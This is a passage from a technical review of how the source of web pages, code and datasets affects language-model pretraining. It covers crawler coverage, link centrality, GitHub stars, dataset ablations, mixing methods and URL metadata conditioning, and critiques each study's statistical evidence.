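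For a check on the real crawl, Ostendorff used a table described in Common Crawl's *Introducing the Host Index* (2025). The table has one row for each known host in each crawl and shows what share of the host's known pages the crawler fetched. Ostendorff compared this share with IBM's GneissWeb labels, which mark every fetched page that passed a quality filter.

Across 5.65 million hosts, the correlation between coverage (the share of a host's known pages that Common Crawl had fetched) and the share of good pages was −0.08. Across this crawl and five others, it ranged from −0.06 to −0.15. Coverage varied little, because Common Crawl had fetched nearly all the known pages of most hosts. But the hosts it had barely crawled were, if anything, better, with a median of 20% good pages, against 4% for hosts it had crawled almost completely.

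If unfetched pages are as good as the fetched pages on the same host, the crawl missed about 58 million good pages whose addresses it already knew. About 62% of these were on 6.5% of hosts. British sites accounted for 23%, and news publishers and scholarly repositories were prominent among the hosts that Ostendorff could categorise.

A better ranking might not recover all the missing news pages. Common Crawl notes on its statistics page that highly ranked sites tend to be underrepresented because its crawler obeys robots.txt and avoids overloading servers. Some of the news pages may therefore be missing because publishers refused the crawler access. Ostendorff does not treat the mismatch as a fault, since Common Crawl set out to make a broad sample of the web for many uses.

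### Training models on the pages a crawler finds

Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) trained models on the pages they selected, unlike Ostendorff, who only counted good pages. In *Craw4LLM*, they simulated three crawlers on a snapshot of 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine. Each crawler collected 20 million pages. At each step, the first visited the known pages with the most incoming links, the second chose known pages at random, and the third visited the known pages with the highest DCLM scores. They then trained a model with 411 million parameters on each collection and averaged its results on 23 tasks. For comparison, they trained an oracle model on pages from the top-scoring tenth of the whole snapshot.

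They also let the link-led and random crawlers collect 40 million pages, from which the DCLM classifier picked the best 20 million.

| Crawler | Pages collected | Result as a share of the oracle's |
|---|---|---|
| Most incoming links | 20 million | 69.5% |
| Random | 20 million | 78.1% |
| Most incoming links, then classifier | 40 million | 83.3% |
| Random, then classifier | 40 million | 87.7% |
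| Classifier-led | 20 million | 95.3% |

The first two rows give the clearest test of links because neither involves a content filter. The link-led crawler did worse than the random one, and did so again when both had twice as many pages. The models were small, and Yu and colleagues trained each only once, so luck may account for part of the difference.

Language cannot explain this result, because all the pages in the snapshot were in English. A more likely reason is that the crawler counted links to individual pages, whereas Ostendorff ranked hosts. On many sites, the pages with the most incoming links are the home page, the login form and the terms of use, which contain little useful training text.

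Yu and colleagues estimate that the classifier-led crawler needs to keep only 21% as many pages as the link-led one to reach the same result. Counting every page it fetched for scoring raises the figure to 48%. Ostendorff's policy would reduce this extra fetching by scoring only about three pages per host before deciding.

Links still helped the classifier-led crawler find good pages, because high-scoring pages tended to link to other high-scoring pages, a pattern that held even two links away. *Neural Prioritisation for Web Crawling* (2025) uses the same tendency to guide search engine crawlers, and *Document Quality Scoring for Web Crawling* (2025) suggests that such estimates could steer a crawler away from sites with mostly poor pages. Knowing which pages link to a page therefore seems more useful than knowing how many do.

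### A site's identity and its popularity

Based on these studies, a developer can predict a page's score moderately well from the scores of a few other pages on the same host, but very poorly from the host's popularity, as measured by its position in the link network. Across twelve classifiers (the ten above and two multilingual ones), Ostendorff's correlations between a host's score and its centrality or PageRank ranged from −0.09 to 0.21. Centrality might still provide useful information that page scores miss, which is why *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) trained models on mixtures chosen by centrality.

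These studies cannot show that a site's reputation is unrelated to whether its pages can be trusted, because they measure quality with a content filter. Gururangan and colleagues found no correspondence between such a filter's scores and the factuality of news outlets. Scores also conflict between classifiers. Across 462,494 documents, DCLM scores had a correlation of −0.46 with those of the Nemotron-CC quality classifier, so pages that one rated highly tended to get low scores from the other.

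A weak correlation with an imperfect proxy reveals almost nothing about the thing itself. Let *c* be centrality, *s* the classifier's score and *a* accuracy. If the correlations of *s* with the other two are known, the correlation between centrality and accuracy can lie anywhere in the range

$$r_{ca} = r_{cs}\,r_{sa} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{cs}^2)(1-r_{sa}^2)}$$

If scores had a correlation of 0.6 with accuracy, which is a generous assumption, and centrality had a correlation of 0.1 with scores, then the correlation between centrality and accuracy could be anywhere from −0.74 to 0.86. Ostendorff's results would therefore be consistent with centrality being either an excellent guide to accuracy or a misleading one.

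Yu and colleagues used tests that come closer to measuring knowledge. On questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the classifier-led model answered 13.2% correctly, the random one 4.6% and the link-led one 1.4%. But a model can do badly on trivia because its training pages contained few facts, even if those facts were correct.

Centrality does well by some other standards. Boldi and Vigna ranked pages from a collection of government sites and found that harmonic centrality was good at identifying those relevant to a search query. Ostendorff also cites Castillo and colleagues (2007), who found that features of the link network helped identify spam better than page text alone. Neither result concerns accuracy directly, but both suggest that links carry information a quality classifier does not use.

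The same caution applies to the finding about identity. A site with a single template and a strict copy editor will get consistent scores even if some of its articles are right and others wrong. To find out whether hosts are consistent in accuracy, researchers would need to check claims on several pages from each of many hosts, within one language, and calculate the intraclass correlation (ICC) of the error rates. Existing expert ratings of news sites would take less work to use, but each rating covers a whole site, so researchers who used them would have to assume that accuracy is consistent across its pages.

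## Training experiments that filter or weight text by source

Researchers test whether text from prominent sources makes a better model by training models on different selections from one pool of documents. This tests the question more directly than correlations with classifier scores, which cannot settle it. Researchers train an identical model on each selection with the same number of tokens, then give every model the same tests. One selection is usually a random sample, which serves as the baseline.

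Even in a matched comparison, a filter can change both which documents the model trains on and how many times it trains on them. A strict filter leaves less text, so the model may repeat the same documents several times while the baseline model is still training on new ones.

Chance also affects the scores. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* test questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

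$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is about 1.5 percentage points for a score of 40% on 1,000 questions. In addition, training starts from random settings and takes documents in random order, so two runs on the same data end with somewhat different scores. Researchers can measure this second effect by repeating each run, but a run can occupy dozens of processors for days, and they often train each model only once.

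To filter training text by source, researchers have selected web hosts by links, selected code by votes, and removed whole datasets. They have also varied how much weight each dataset gets in the training mixture.

### Hosts chosen by their links

Li and colleagues tried PageRank as one of the filters for their DCLM corpus. According to *Hubs or Fringes*, none of the PageRank quantiles they selected did better than uniform sampling.

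In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni and colleagues then tried other measures of a host's position. They used a pool of crawled pages from the DCLM project, already cleaned and deduplicated, and a map of 439.6 million links between 13.9 million hosts. They gave each document its host's score. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens and averaged the models' accuracy across 23 tasks.

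Their main measure was betweenness centrality, which counts how often a host lies on the shortest route between two others:

$$B(v) = \sum_{a,\,b} \frac{n_{ab}(v)}{n_{ab}}$$

The sum covers every pair of other hosts, *a* and *b*. For each pair, *n*<sub>ab</sub> is the number of shortest paths of links from *a* to *b*, and *n*<sub>ab</sub>(*v*) is the number of those that pass through host *v*. If four shortest paths join two hosts and three of them pass through *v*, that pair adds 3/4 to *v*'s score. A host with few incoming links can still score well if it connects two parts of the web that have few other links between them. Sites such as facebook.com, google.com and youtube.com scored highest, and sites such as a dance-film company's website and a personal writing blog scored lowest.

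The researchers selected the most central hosts, the least central hosts, or some of each. They compared these selections with the DCLM classifier and WebOrganizer, which weights pages by topic and format. In place of PageRank, they used eigenvector centrality, a closely related measure that takes less computation.

| Text selected by | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 39.8 |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | 39.6 |
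| Highest betweenness | 39.4 |
| Lowest betweenness | 40.0 |
| Half highest, half lowest betweenness | 41.4 |
| Topic and format weights | 42.1 |
| Quality classifier | 42.3 |
| Topic and format weights, with classifier | 43.4 |
| Half highest, half lowest betweenness, with classifier | 43.8 |

Favouring prominent hosts did not help. The best rule based on links alone took half its text from the most obscure hosts, so it was not a reputation filter in the usual sense, and it scored lower than the classifier. Ranking hosts within each country might work better, since Ostendorff found that PageRank correlated positively with classifier scores among hosts in the same top-level domain.

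The gain of 1.6 points over random selection is also fragile. More than half of it came from three of the 23 tasks: common-sense questions, bracket matching and logic puzzles from a law school admission test. On the common-sense questions, where guessing gives 20%, the half-and-half model scored 31.8% and the model trained on randomly selected text scored 24.1%. But a model trained on a mix with a quarter of its text from central hosts scored 20.1%, and one less than a third of the size, trained on randomly selected text, scored 26.8%. These swings look more like noise than an effect of links. Badoni and colleagues also tried ten selections without the classifier, based on betweenness or a related measure, Katz centrality. These averaged 40.3, and the best scored 41.4. When they used the same half-and-half rule to train a model with 412 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens, it scored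 31.5, a point below random selection. Badoni and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more, but two sizes are too few to show a trend.

Badoni and colleagues also concluded that central hosts help with symbolic puzzles, while peripheral hosts help with factual knowledge and common sense. Their evidence is stronger for factual knowledge. The random model answered 15.3% of *Jeopardy!* questions. Models trained on the most central hosts answered 10.1% or 12.0%, depending on how centrality was measured, and those trained on the least central answered 14.5% or 16.5%. This fits the earlier crawling experiment, in which a model trained on heavily linked pages did worst at trivia. The classifier had a much larger effect, raising the score to 26.8%.

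The evidence on puzzles is weak. The paper reports a gain of 1.4 points for central hosts under Katz centrality, which scores a host higher when other high-scoring hosts link to it. But it lists the random model's average on the four puzzle tasks as 19.0, when that model's individual task scores average 19.6. The corrected gain is 0.8 points, compared with 0.6 for peripheral hosts. One of the four tasks appears to have only 32 questions, since its scores move in steps of 3.1 points, and one more correct answer on it would raise the four-task average by 0.8.

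Combining links with the classifier gave the best score of all, and each of 18 such combinations beat the classifier alone, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. However, all 18 comparisons use the same classifier-only run, so an unusually low score in that run could explain the whole pattern. The links may also have had little effect on which pages were selected. Before multiplying the scores, Badoni and colleagues converted each score *s* to exp(*s* − *s*<sub>max</sub>), where *s*<sub>max</sub> is the highest score. Facebook's betweenness was 0.198, the highest they list, and most hosts' scores were below 0.00001. With these numbers, the formula gives Facebook 1 and nearly every other host 0.82, so centrality would hardly change the ranking and the combined rule would select almost the same pages as the classifier. If they applied the formula to these raw scores, the extra 1.5 points are poor evidence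 that links add anything.

Selecting text by links takes less computation than selecting it by topic and format. Computing betweenness for the whole map took less than six hours on four processors, while the topic and format method needed 512 small training runs.

### Code repositories chosen by their stars

Users of GitHub, a site that hosts program code, can star a repository, much as Reddit users vote for a post. Several developers, including those of The Pile, had kept only repositories with enough stars, assuming that popular code is good code. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues tested this assumption for the BigCode project in *SantaCoder* (2023). Their models are far behind current ones, but the experiment is still an unusually direct test of a reputation signal.

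One experiment started with 268 gigabytes of Python, Java and JavaScript from The Stack. Keeping only repositories with at least five stars removed 69% of the data, leaving 83 gigabytes. More than 40% of the original files came from repositories with no stars. The experiment trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on each version of the data for 118 billion tokens.

One set of tests asked the models to write a function from a description, and hidden checks decided whether it worked. The measure was pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct. Ben Allal and colleagues estimated it from 200 attempts per problem. If *c* of these are correct, the standard formula is

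$$\text{pass@100} = 1 - \binom{200-c}{100} \Big/ \binom{200}{100}$$

A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts therefore gets 50% for it. A second kind of test, fill-in-the-middle, measured how often the model exactly restored one line removed from a working function.

| Test | Language | All repositories | Five or more stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, pass@100 | Java | 35% | 30% |
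| | JavaScript | 33% | 30% |
| | Python | 36% | 31% |
| MBPP, pass@100 | Java | 54% | 49% |
| | JavaScript | 64% | 59% |
| | Python | 67% | 63% |
| Fill-in-the-middle | Java | 64% | 54% |
| | JavaScript | 61% | 57% |
| | Python | 42% | 37% |

The stars model did worse on all nine comparisons, by 3 to 5 points on pass@100 and by 4 to 10 on fill-in-the-middle. (The paper's text gives slightly different ranges, 3 to 6 and 5 to 11.) It did a little better at describing Python functions in English, scoring 18.04 against 17.67 on a measure of overlap with human descriptions. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute this to the starred code containing more Python, 32% against about 28%, though the extra Python did not help the model write Python.

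The stars filter removed far more text than the other filters tested, so the smaller dataset might explain the result. Both models were trained on 118 billion tokens, so the stars model's training repeated each file about 3.2 times as often as the baseline's. Assuming three to four characters per token, the stars model was trained on four to six passes through its data, compared with one or two for the baseline. Earlier research suggests that up to four passes do little harm, so repetition may have reduced the stars model's performance late in training.

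Ben Allal and colleagues reply that the two models' scores separated early in training. Neither model had started its second pass over the data by then, so repetition probably doesn't explain the gap. But the timing doesn't show whether the gap came from the code's quality or its variety. A third model, trained on a random 83 gigabytes from all repositories, would have shown how much of the gap came from having less code.

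Stars may also be a poor guide to the quality of individual files, because people give them to whole repositories, often because the software is useful, and a popular program can contain thousands of ordinary files. The tests used short, self-contained functions, which may be more common in exercises and small personal projects that nobody stars. The result therefore shows that stars were a bad filter for this kind of task, but not that starred code is worse by a professional programmer's standards.

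For their final model, Ben Allal and colleagues dropped the stars filter. They removed more near-duplicates and screened out files with few or no comments and files that were nearly all comments. Recent developers who reuse BigCode's data have other priorities. *OPEN-1B* lists a licence screen and the removal of duplicate files as the steps for its code.

### Removing whole datasets

A source can also be an entire dataset, such as a collection of books. To measure the value of such sources, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, sorted the 22 datasets in The Pile into nine groups. They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on all nine groups and nine more models that each left out a different group. They then trained every model further on a set of questions and answers and tested it on 27 other question sets.

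| Group removed | Share of text removed | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Social media and forums | 1% | +0.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 7% | −1.4 |
| Legal texts | 9% | −0.6 |
| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −1.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 |

Removing Common Crawl lowered the average score the most, but Common Crawl was also the largest group. For each percent of the corpus removed, the average score fell by 0.39 for books, 0.20 for pages linked from Reddit and 0.18 for Common Crawl. By this rough measure, pages that Reddit users had voted for helped about as much as crawled pages. However, The Pile's developers had already filtered the crawl with a classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages, so the result does not show how voted-for pages compare with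 unfiltered text.

A specialist source did not always matter most for questions on its own subject. Removing academic papers raised scores on academic questions by 2.2, while removing Common Crawl lowered them by 5.9. Removing PubMed had a more predictable effect, lowering biomedical scores by 5.8. Longpre and colleagues suggest that crawled pages and books cover so many subjects that they can partly replace a specialist collection. They advise developers to include as many sources as possible.

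Scores on single subjects are too noisy to support finer conclusions. Removing Wikipedia, which made up only 2% of the text, appeared to raise scores on one group of questions by 7.2 and lower them on questions about web pages by 5.3. All nine models trained with some of the text removed did worse on the web questions than the model trained on all of it, even the one that lacked only legal texts. Perhaps every source helps with those questions, but there was only one full-data model, and it may have scored high on them by chance.

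Longpre and colleagues also tested content filters on a different corpus, C4. They used PaLM's quality classifier, which Google trained on Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The mildest filter, which kept 91% of the text, raised the average score by 2.5. Stricter filters helped less, and keeping 46% raised it by only 0.7. Which text they removed mattered more than how much. Keeping 73% of the text raised the average score by 1.2 when they discarded the pages the classifier rated lowest, but lowered it by 3.1 when they discarded the pages it rated highest.

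Scores fell as researchers filtered out more text that a commercial classifier rated as toxic (insulting, obscene or threatening). Scores were 2.7 below the baseline when 61% of the text was left. The strictest filters also removed a lot of harmless text, which probably explains part of the drop.

Source and content filters both changed how often the models produced toxic language. The quality filter increased toxic language, even though it improved answers to questions. On the overall measure, leaving out books reduced toxic language by 6.2 and leaving out Reddit-linked pages reduced it by 5.2, while leaving out Wikipedia increased it by 4.2. Books score well with quality classifiers but contain more profanity and sexual material than the other sources, so adding them for their good prose may make a model swear more.

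Later evidence from Li and colleagues goes against the advice to include every source. They added several parts of RedPajama, a dataset that combines web crawls with sources such as Wikipedia, books and academic papers, to their own filtered crawl. Test scores did not improve. Even when they filtered the added sources with the classifier they had used on the crawl and kept only the best-scoring documents, the additions lowered the scores of a model with about 1.4 billion parameters. They argue that strict filtering had made the crawl better than the curated sources, at least by these tests. The classifier's scores may also be unreliable for text such as academic papers, since it was trained on answers to instructions and simple explanations. Longpre and colleagues similarly found that the PaLM classifier gave low scores to academic papers, biomedical papers and code.

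The two studies suggest that the value of a trusted source depends on the data it is added to. Books and Reddit-linked pages improved a mixture that contained a loosely filtered crawl, but curated sources did not improve a crawl that a classifier had already cut to its top tenth.

### Weighting by dataset or by topic

Developers who keep every source still have to decide how much of each to use. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, survey the methods. The simplest is to weight each group by its size, a common default that researchers also use as a baseline. *OPEN-1B* describes a current model trained this way, with weights that follow each dataset's size on disk. Another simple method, temperature sampling, changes a group's natural share *p*<sub>i</sub> to

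$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Setting *T* above 1 increases the share of small groups and reduces that of large ones. If two groups hold 90% and 10% of the text, setting *T* to 2 changes their shares to 75% and 25%.

RegMix takes more compute because it trains many tiny models and predicts the best weights from their results. The Olmo 3 team used a version of it in the mixture search described earlier.

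All these methods need the text sorted into groups, which can be sources or topics. In *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models*, Peng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) compared grouping by source with grouping by topic on SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. SlimPajama has seven sources: two web crawls, books, Wikipedia, academic papers from arXiv, code from GitHub, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange.

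To obtain topics, they used software to turn each of 591 million documents into numbers representing its meaning, then grouped similar documents into 10,000 clusters. They had a language model summarise a few documents from each cluster. They then merged the clusters into 300 and reduced these to 12 topics, such as science, health and entertainment. The labels were rough, as the language model's first choice matched the assigned topic 57% of the time when they asked it to label documents directly.

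They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, using the same mixing methods on the seven sources and on the 12 topics.

| Mixing method | Grouped by source | Grouped by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, no weights | 43.49 | 43.49 |
| RegMix | 43.89 | 44.39 |
| Temperature sampling | 43.81 | 44.67 |
| More science | – | 45.06 |
| More science, relationships and health | – | 45.23 |

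Weighting data by topic gave higher average accuracy on nine tasks than weighting it by source, by 0.50 percentage points with RegMix and 0.86 with temperature sampling. Peng and colleagues point out that one source can hold both useful and less useful topics, so changing the source's weight affects them all. C4, for instance, contains both science and entertainment.

The two largest gains, from adding more science and related topics, are less convincing because Peng and colleagues had already tested the effect of adding each topic on the same tasks and chosen the ones that helped. Three of the nine tasks were mostly science questions. Adding science raised the average on those three from 54.52 to 58.05, while the average on four common-sense tasks stayed at 44.42. This shows that developers can raise a model's scores on known tests by choosing its training text, but it is weaker evidence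 that science pages make a model better in general.

Even the comparisons that use the same mixing method are not quite equal, because twelve groups allow finer control than seven, whatever the groups represent. Peng and colleagues also treated each whole dataset as a source, which is the coarsest kind, and two of the seven were general web crawls. Their result is therefore little evidence about weighting individual hosts.

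More recent work suggests that sources and topics also need different searches. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the mixing method developed for Olmo 3. They sort text into *m* groups, with the shares written as a list *p*, and train small models on at least 3(*m* + 1) different mixtures. They then fit a formula for the error on each test *i*:

$$\hat{f}_i(p) = c_i + \exp(A_i \cdot p)$$

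Here *c*<sub>i</sub> is a constant, and *A*<sub>i</sub> holds one number for each group. A negative number means more text from that group lowers the predicted error. A program searches for the mixture with the lowest average error, with a penalty for moving far from the groups' natural proportions. It also limits repetition by capping each group's share. If a group has *N* tokens and the training run uses *R*, a limit of *k* passes caps the share at *kN*/*R*. With a limit of four passes, a group of 5 billion tokens can supply at most 20% of a 100-billion-token run.

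Chen, Murray and colleagues tested dense trial mixtures, which contain some text from every group, and sparse ones, which leave some groups out. Searches based on sparse mixtures gave better results when text was grouped by topic, while those based on dense mixtures gave better results when it was grouped by source. They suggest that the best mixture by topic omits a few useless topics, while the best mixture by source uses every source because people had picked the sources for their quality. If so, a developer gains more from removing bad topics than from removing datasets already chosen with care.

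Dividing the data into more groups increases the number of trial runs needed to choose weights. By the rule above, seven sources need 24 runs, 12 topics need 39, and the 24 topics in Olmix's main experiments need 75. But the weights can make a large difference. In one test, Chen, Murray and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens sorted into 64 groups. Their best mixture took about a third of the training steps to match the final result of weighting each group by its size.

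### Model size, language and authors

Nearly all these experiments used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones companies now sell. Small models can still rank mixtures for somewhat larger ones. Chen, Murray and colleagues trained small and billion-parameter models on the same mixtures, and the two sets of rankings correlated at 0.89 or higher when the small models had at least 15 million parameters, but at 0.73 when they had 1 million. Peng and colleagues used models with nominally 1 million parameters for RegMix, which may have worsened the weights it chose for both sources and topics.

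Results that agree across models of up to a billion parameters may not hold for larger ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that the ranking of filtered and unfiltered text can reverse with scale. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained for long enough, made its best predictions after training on an unfiltered pool. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions, and this showed no sign of changing even after 100 billion tokens. The paper tested content filters, but the same could happen with source filters, since a larger model may be better at learning from mixed text without being harmed by the bad parts. Discarding unstarred code or text from obscure hosts might then harm large models more than the ones researchers tested.

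A half-point difference between single runs is also weak evidence, whether it favours selecting by source or by content. Results deserve the most confidence when they recur across tasks or languages, like the harm from the stars filter, or are large, like the classifier's gain on trivia.

Longpre and colleagues and the researchers who used the DCLM pool studied only English. Their results may not carry over to languages with less text online, where discarding three quarters of the pages is harder to justify and classifiers are often worse. In such a language, a list of trusted hosts could be more useful than it was in English, or losing the text it excludes could do more harm.

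None of these experiments selects text by individual author, and a brief search found no others that do. Academic papers would be practical for such an experiment because they name their authors. A researcher could train one model on papers by highly cited authors and another on papers by everyone else, matching the two sets by subject, year and number of tokens. Comparing these with a third model, trained on papers that a classifier selected from the same collection, would show whether knowing the author adds anything to what the classifier can judge from the text.

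## Training experiments that tell the model the source

Developers who doubt a source can label its documents instead of removing them or giving them less weight. The label, such as the host's address, goes before the text. If en.wikipedia.org precedes encyclopaedia articles and boards.4chan.org precedes forum posts, the model can learn to predict different text after each address. Ordinary pretraining omits these labels, so it presents a joke about a company's chief executive and a biography of the same person as the same kind of text.

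### Labelling each page with its host

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ordinary web pages. Its method, MeCo ("metadata conditioning then cooldown"), puts a label such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before every document for the first 90% of training. The training program scores the model only on predicting the document, not the label. The last 10% of training leaves the labels out so that the model also works without them.

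A model needs some unlabelled documents in its training to do well when tested without labels. In such tests, a model trained only on labelled text averaged 50.3% on ten sets of questions, while an ordinary model averaged 55.7%. Scattering unlabelled documents throughout training gave 56.4%, and saving them for the end gave 56.7%.

These models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. The labels also helped models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and models trained on C4 and RefinedWeb.

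The one-point gain is not large compared with the noise. With about 1,000 questions in each set, the average has a standard error of about half a point, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. Half of the gain came from one set of elementary science questions, where the score rose 5.2 points, and three of the ten scores fell. The agreement across model sizes and corpora is better evidence than the main comparison.

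Only one of the ten sets, TruthfulQA, asks about common misconceptions. The labelled model scored 38.5% on it and the ordinary model 35.2%. But an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens scored 37.8%, as did one trained on text that a classifier had filtered further. The labels therefore improved truthfulness only slightly more than extra text or stricter filtering did.

Labels also let users steer the finished model by putting a web address before a question. Gao and colleagues chose an address to suit each test, and it did not have to be real. For the science questions, they made up www.factquizmaster.com. The chosen addresses raised the labelled model's average from 56.7% to 57.2% and the ordinary model's by only 0.1 points. The effect was larger when the prompt contained no worked examples. On common-sense questions, the labelled model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% after the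 address of a real trivia site, and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The labelled model's free writing was also much less toxic when it started from en.wikipedia.org.

To find out what the labels contribute, Gao and colleagues replaced each host's name with a random string. The average stayed at 56.7%, so to benefit from labels in training, the model apparently needs only a sign of which pages belong together, not a name it recognises. Short topic labels written by a language model, such as "technology leader biography", did almost as well, at 56.6%, but writing them took about as much computing time as training the model. Labels with only the end of the address, such as "org", gave 56.2%. The noise is too large to rank these labels, but the result for random strings counts against the idea that labels work by telling the model about a host's reputation.

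Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may learn which groups of pages are most useful and draw more from them, or the groups may help it organise what it learns, regardless of the pages' quality. Labelling could replace a quality filter only if the first explanation is right, and their experiments do not show whether it is.

### Which labels speed up training

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared several kinds of label on FineWeb-Edu. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, labelling 90% of the text and spreading the unlabelled text evenly through training. A model given each page's full address as the label matched, after 60 billion tokens, a model trained without labels on 100 billion. Labels giving a page's educational score, or its topic and format, did not speed up training, and adding them to the address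 cancelled the address's benefit.

The topic labels were still useful for steering. When Fan and colleagues put a suitable topic label before each test question, the average score of the model trained on such labels rose from 46.7% to 47.5%. However, they could not reproduce the MeCo result, as their version averaged 46.7%, the same as ordinary training. They note that their text, model and testing software all differed from those in the original experiment.

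*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same group, changed the conclusion about quality and topic. The quality labels in the first paper had only three possible values because of FineWeb-Edu's cut-off at a score of 3. The follow-up used more detailed labels and got most of the benefit of the full address.

| Label before each document | Average accuracy on nine tasks (%) |
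|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full address | 47.7 |
| Host only | 47.2 |
| Rest of the address, without the host | 46.9 |
| Educational score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Educational score, two digits | 47.3 |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in a language model's own words | 47.3 |
| Five new tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 |

A detailed quality score, which comes from the text alone, helped about as much as the host. The gain in the last row is harder to explain, because five identical tokens carry no information about a document. Fan and colleagues found that the model attended to these tokens differently in good and poor documents, so it may have used them to store its own estimate of quality. Alternatively, some of the gains in the table may be noise. Each label that beat ordinary training got three runs, but the ordinary model's scores exactly match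 those in the first paper and probably come from a single run.

Full addresses may have an advantage that has little to do with source. The part after the host, such as "/wiki/Metadata", often summarises the page and so reveals some of the words the model is about to predict. This makes the text easier to predict without necessarily teaching the model more. The host's name reveals less but still produced half of the gain.

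Address labels also seemed to help models represent individual authors. Fan and colleagues took 2,157 articles by 13 writers for the *Guardian* and trained a small classifier to identify the writer from a model's internal activity. The classifier was most accurate for models trained with address labels or detailed topic labels. All the articles came from one newspaper, so the host's name could not have identified the writer. The models had presumably learned differences in style.

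At least one developer has used source labels in a large model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting each document's type, language, subject and source before its text. Unlike Gao and colleagues, the developers at first trained the model to predict the labels too, but stopped later in training. They did not publish a comparison with a model of the same size trained without labels.

### When labels make a model worse

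A model trained with labels gets less practice at working out what kind of text it is reading. Suppose *z* is the hidden source of a text. A model that has only the opening words has to consider every source they might have come from:

$$P(\text{next word} \mid \text{opening}) = \sum_z P(z \mid \text{opening}) \, P(\text{next word} \mid \text{opening}, z)$$

Labelling training text with its source, *z*, makes it easier for the model to learn the last term, how each source writes. But when the label is present, learning the first term, how to recognise a source from a few words, improves the model's predictions less.

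Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this on artificial sentences. They built each sentence in five steps, replacing symbols with longer strings of symbols, and used one of two sets of rules at each step. Each of the 32 possible combinations acted as a hidden source. They trained models with labels that revealed which rules were used at none, one, three or all five steps, and hid the labels in half of the training text. Then they gave each model the start of a sentence, without a label, and measured how often it finished the sentence grammatically.

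| Steps revealed in training | 5-token opening | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Given only five tokens, the models trained on detailed labels almost always failed. A classifier trained on their internal activity identified the rules no better than chance, while one trained on the unlabelled model's activity did better than chance. With longer openings, the labelled models did as well as the unlabelled one, and those with partial labels did slightly better. All the models had nearly the same average error at predicting the next token, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the problem.

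The results on real text follow the same pattern, but the differences are far smaller. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, address labels raised the average by 1.1 points when the prompt included five worked examples, and by 0.2 when it included none. The model can infer more about the kind of text it is reading from five quiz questions than from one. Even with short prompts, the labels did not make models trained on real text fail as those trained on artificial text did, perhaps because a few words of English are much better evidence of their source than five symbols from an invented grammar.

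### Source labels and the capacity to store facts

The MeCo experiments followed a suggestion by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who tested labels in *Physics of Language Models* on artificial data in which they could count the facts. They generated short biographies of invented people, with details such as a birth date and an employer, and estimated how many bits of this information a model stored per parameter. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

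Allen-Zhu and Li then added junk biographies to the training text. These made up seven eighths of the text and described people from a separate pool of 100 million, so large that most of them appeared once or not at all. Although each useful fact still appeared 100 times, the model stored about a twentieth as much useful information as before. When Allen-Zhu and Li put one special token in front of every useful biography, the reduction shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The token had no prior meaning, and nothing in the training indicated that it marked the better text.

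This supports the idea that a model can learn on its own which sources are useful. But the junk was useless only because its facts came up too rarely for the model to learn them, not because it was false or worse written than the rest. When the junk instead repeated facts about the same 1,000 people, it did no harm. The experiment therefore shows that labels can point a model to facts that recur, but popular falsehoods also recur.

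### Whether models learn which sources are reliable

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested reliability more directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on sources that were right or wrong. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, or aliases. The training text included definitions, which stated whom an alias stood for, and questions with answers about that person. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers, while those with the unreliable tag did not. For example, an alias with an unreliable definition as Socrates might come with answers that were false of Socrates.

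In a second stage, they trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags and no questions. The model then answered questions about new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage showed which definitions were right, so the difference must have come from what the model had learned about the tags in the first stage. They call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

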